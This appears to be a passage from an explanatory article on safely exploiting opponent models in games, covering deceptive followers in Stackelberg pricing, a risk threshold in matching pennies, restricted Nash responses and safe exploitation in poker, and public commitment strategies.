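Birmpas and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the follower can efficiently calculate which false payoffs would benefit him most. The leader might detect the lie if no set of payoffs could explain the follower's responses, but a follower who consistently acts on one false set avoids this. The only general limit is that he can't push the leader below the payoff it could guarantee itself however he responds. In the sale that payoff is zero, because the customer can always leave.

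The leader can defend itself by deciding in advance how it will use what it learns. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that carefully designed policies reduce the loss from followers who imitate another type, although computing the best policy is intractable. Suppose a store sells a product worth 1 to every customer, and going elsewhere is worth 0.2 to 80% of them and 0.9 to the rest. If everyone were honest, charging each customer what the model recommends would earn the store 0.66 per customer. If the first group imitated the second, the store would earn only 0.10. A fixed price of 0.8 for everyone earns 0.64 and gives nobody a reason to lie. Compared with that fixed price, relying on the model could gain the store at most 0.02 per customer and could lose it 0.54.

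### The one-in-six rule

A forecaster in matching pennies has a similar choice. Against an opponent who plays heads 60% of the time, it can ignore its model and guess at random, follow its model and always guess heads, or mix the two. Let w be the weight it puts on always guessing heads, with the rest on random guessing.

| Weight w | Share of guesses that are heads | Average gain if the opponent stays at 60% heads | Loss if the opponent anticipates this and plays tails |
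|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If the opponent has anticipated the guess with probability q, the forecaster's average gain is:

(1 − q) × 0.2w − q × w = w × (0.2 − 1.2q)

This is positive only if q is below one in six. Lowering the weight w reduces the loss from a mistake, but it doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces the gain by the same proportion.

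A stronger pattern justifies more risk. A forecaster that would gain g per round by fully exploiting a pattern should do so if the probability that the opponent anticipates this is below g/(1 + g). The threshold is 9% against a player who chooses heads 55% of the time, and 44% against one who switches sides in 90% of rounds.

The formula assumes that an opponent who notices will counterattack. If the opponent only moves to 50% heads, the forecaster loses nothing. In a repeated game, the forecaster can also watch for signs of a counterattack. A player who chooses heads 60% of the time produces five tails in a row only about 1% of the time, so the forecaster could stop after such a run. It would then usually lose about 5 points to a sudden switch, which is still as much as it gains from 25 rounds of successful exploitation. The bias may also be bait, and the opponent loses nothing by playing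 heads 60% of the time while the forecaster guesses at random to collect data.

### Preparing for a model that is partly wrong

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, turned this problem into a game that a computer can solve. In their method, the restricted Nash response, the opponent follows the forecaster's model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains, the free opponent knows what the forecaster believes. The forecaster plays an equilibrium strategy for this modified game, which is the ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

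In matching pennies, the method leads back to the one-in-six rule. If p is 75%, the modeled part of the opponent plays heads in 45% of all rounds. The free part can bring the total to 50% by playing heads in another 5% of all rounds. The forecaster then has no bias to exploit and keeps guessing at random. The free part can cancel the bias until p reaches five sixths. Above that, the forecaster should always guess heads.

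Poker offers more room for compromise because a strategy covers a huge number of situations, and some changes expose the player much less than others. Johanson and colleagues modeled several programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em and computed a full best response and a restricted response to each. They chose p so that the restricted response could lose no more than about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand to a perfect opponent in a simplified version of the game. The table shows winnings in the same unit. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

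| Program modeled | Near-equilibrium strategy against it | Restricted response against it | Best response against it | Restricted response, average against eight programs | Best response, average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | 57 | −14 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 46 | −148 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |

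The best responses won the most against the programs they were built for but did badly against others. A60 is weak enough to lose 2,170 to the best response built for it, yet it beat every best response built for a different program. Against their targets, the restricted responses won about two to seven times as much as the near-equilibrium strategy. Averaged over all eight programs, they did about as well as that strategy, which won 56 per hand.

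These opponents were fixed programs, so the figures show what happens when a forecaster has modeled the wrong opponent, which is only part of the danger from an opponent that changes on purpose. The limit on the restricted response's worst-case loss still applies to such an opponent, but it is exact only in the simplified game for which the researchers calculated it.

### Playing with the opponent's money

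Another approach is to take risks only with winnings that came from the opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) presents algorithms that do this and still guarantee at least the value of the game on average. The two had earlier conjectured that no such method could exist, according to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023).

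The method depends on what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. An opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the forecaster's equilibrium strategies. The forecaster keeps a running total of their value and departs from equilibrium only if the most it could lose on average is no larger than this total.

In matching pennies, the opponent cannot make the kind of mistake that gives the forecaster a gift. When the forecaster guesses heads half the time, heads and tails are equally good for the opponent, so even always choosing heads doesn't lower the opponent's expected winnings. The forecaster's total from gifts therefore stays at zero, and if it insists on safety, it can never begin to exploit the opponent's bias.

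Suppose the opponent may also fold, which loses it half a point. Folding is always a mistake, and after two folds the forecaster has 1 point to risk. It could risk the whole point on guessing heads once. If the opponent plays heads, the total rises to 2. If it plays tails, the total falls to zero and the forecaster returns to random guessing. Against a player who stays at 60% heads, a forecaster that continues in this way has a two-thirds chance of eventually running out. If it puts a weight of 0.2 on guessing heads, the chance falls to 13%, because tails must then outnumber heads by five to use up the point. The weight matters a great deal here, unlike in the one-round calculation, because a smaller weight makes the forecaster less likely to run out before it can benefit from the bias.

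### Checking the strategy instead of the model

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines several of these ideas. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in different kinds of situation. It treats a frequency as exploitable only if the whole range of plausible values lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The probability of even one false alarm during a match is at most 5%. The program then computes a restricted response and calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds a preset limit, the program tries a more cautious version before using any response.

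A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit but can't push its average loss beyond the budget, even if the opponent deliberately misled the program. However, this protection also makes the program ignore small biases. A player who chooses heads 60% of the time would be borderline by its standard, and the program would almost never act on the bias.

Li and Huang tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. Against one opponent with a strong bias, giving the model half the weight captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exposure of a full best response. The program earned 6.2 times as much as one that exploited opponents only after confirming that doing so made money.

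Mixing the equilibrium with the best response is as good as any other compromise in matching pennies, but it was far worse in Leduc hold'em. A program that mixed the two, using the same estimates as Li and Huang's program, could lose 2.04 chips per hand to a perfect opponent, compared with 0.15 for theirs. The best response was so exploitable that playing it even part of the time pushed the possible loss over the allowed limit.

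The forecaster also takes risks to gather information. A poker player who folds does not show her cards, so a program may have to play hands it would normally avoid to see its opponent's cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of worst-case limit to these exploratory moves.

Other researchers have extended the trade-off to games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed. Damer and Gini propose a method that lets the forecaster set its confidence in the prediction and how much risk it will accept. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted Nash response to such games and to games with more than two players.

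### Why the best poker programs hardly modeled their opponents

Libratus was the first AI to defeat top humans in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Jeary and Turrini say it was designed to play as close to a Nash equilibrium as possible. According to Li and Huang, the other superhuman poker programs of the past decade were also based on approximating a Nash equilibrium.

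One reason is that equilibrium play already profits from many mistakes. A poker player, unlike a player of matching pennies, can make gifts, such as folding a hand she should have played. The near-equilibrium strategy in the 2007 tests had no model of the programs it faced and did not lose to any of them, but it won only 93 per hand from A60 when 2,170 was possible.

Learning about an opponent also takes many hands. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands to build each model, and needed about 1 million for a reasonable result. The programs they modeled played the same way throughout, which a professional would not do. Luck also makes it hard to tell whether a new strategy is working. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player with an advantage of 10 units per hand would need more than a million hands to be 95% sure of having won overall.

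Nobody can compute exact equilibria for large games. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the result back to the full game. Their basic strategy is therefore already exploitable to some extent. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst case of the program's own starting strategy instead of the true value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also argues that the traditional standard is too strict, and warns that many methods for exploiting opponents are vulnerable to modeling errors and deception.

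Recent tools add opponent models to an equilibrium solver. Pitt (2026) reported in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* that a commercial program for studying pot-limit Omaha, another form of poker, now lets users specify an opponent's mistakes and work out how to exploit them. Users can also practice against profiles of different players. However, the user supplies the model and bears the risk that it is wrong. Li and Huang's program builds its own model during play, but its safety check requires searching the entire game, which is feasible only for small games.

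### Secrecy, randomness and commitment

A forecaster can also try to make itself harder to anticipate. Keeping the formula secret helped in Kenya, where participants mostly guessed it wrong. But how much opponents can infer about a hidden rule depends on how simple it is and how much feedback they get. Rock-paper-scissors players, who saw the result of every round, beat the simplest bots without being told how they worked.

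A small risk of discovery adds up over repeated rounds. Suppose an opponent has a 1% chance per round of working out that the forecaster always guesses heads. After 19 rounds, the chance that it has worked this out is more than one in six. A forecaster that can't see its results should then stop, but one that can see them may continue for longer, because a run of correct guesses is evidence that the opponent hasn't noticed.

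Secrecy is also less useful against an opponent that manipulates what the forecaster learns. The plan of playing Top and then Bottom works against any algorithm that rarely chooses an action with a much worse record than another. Several common algorithms fit that description, so the opponent doesn't need to know which of them it faces. The dishonest customer needs to know even less, because he only has to expect that the store will charge whatever he seems willing to pay.

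An equilibrium mix protects the forecaster in a zero-sum game, but in other games randomizing is not enough. For example, an opponent who plays Top and then Bottom misleads algorithms such as multiplicative weights, a standard learning method that randomizes its choices.

A forecaster that makes a public commitment announces its strategy and does not change it in response to the opponent. Ling and Brown (2021), in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, note that security agencies have used such strategies to patrol airports and prevent wildlife poaching. Suppose rangers can guard one of two sites each day, and a successful raid is worth 2 to a poacher at the first site and 1 at the second. If the rangers guard the first site with probability two thirds, the poacher earns an average of 0.67 at either site, so knowing the probabilities does not help him. If they always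 guarded the first site, he would go to the second and earn 1. The rangers can publish their probabilities, but they have to keep each day's choice secret until it is too late for the poacher to react.

Commitment also removes the reward for misleading the forecaster, as the store's fixed price did. But to choose a good commitment, the forecaster needs to know what its opponents want. If it learned this from people who expected it to use their answers, they may have misled it before it announced its commitment. The store's fixed price works only if the store has a reliable estimate of how many customers will pay 0.8, for example from sales made before customers had any reason to pretend.
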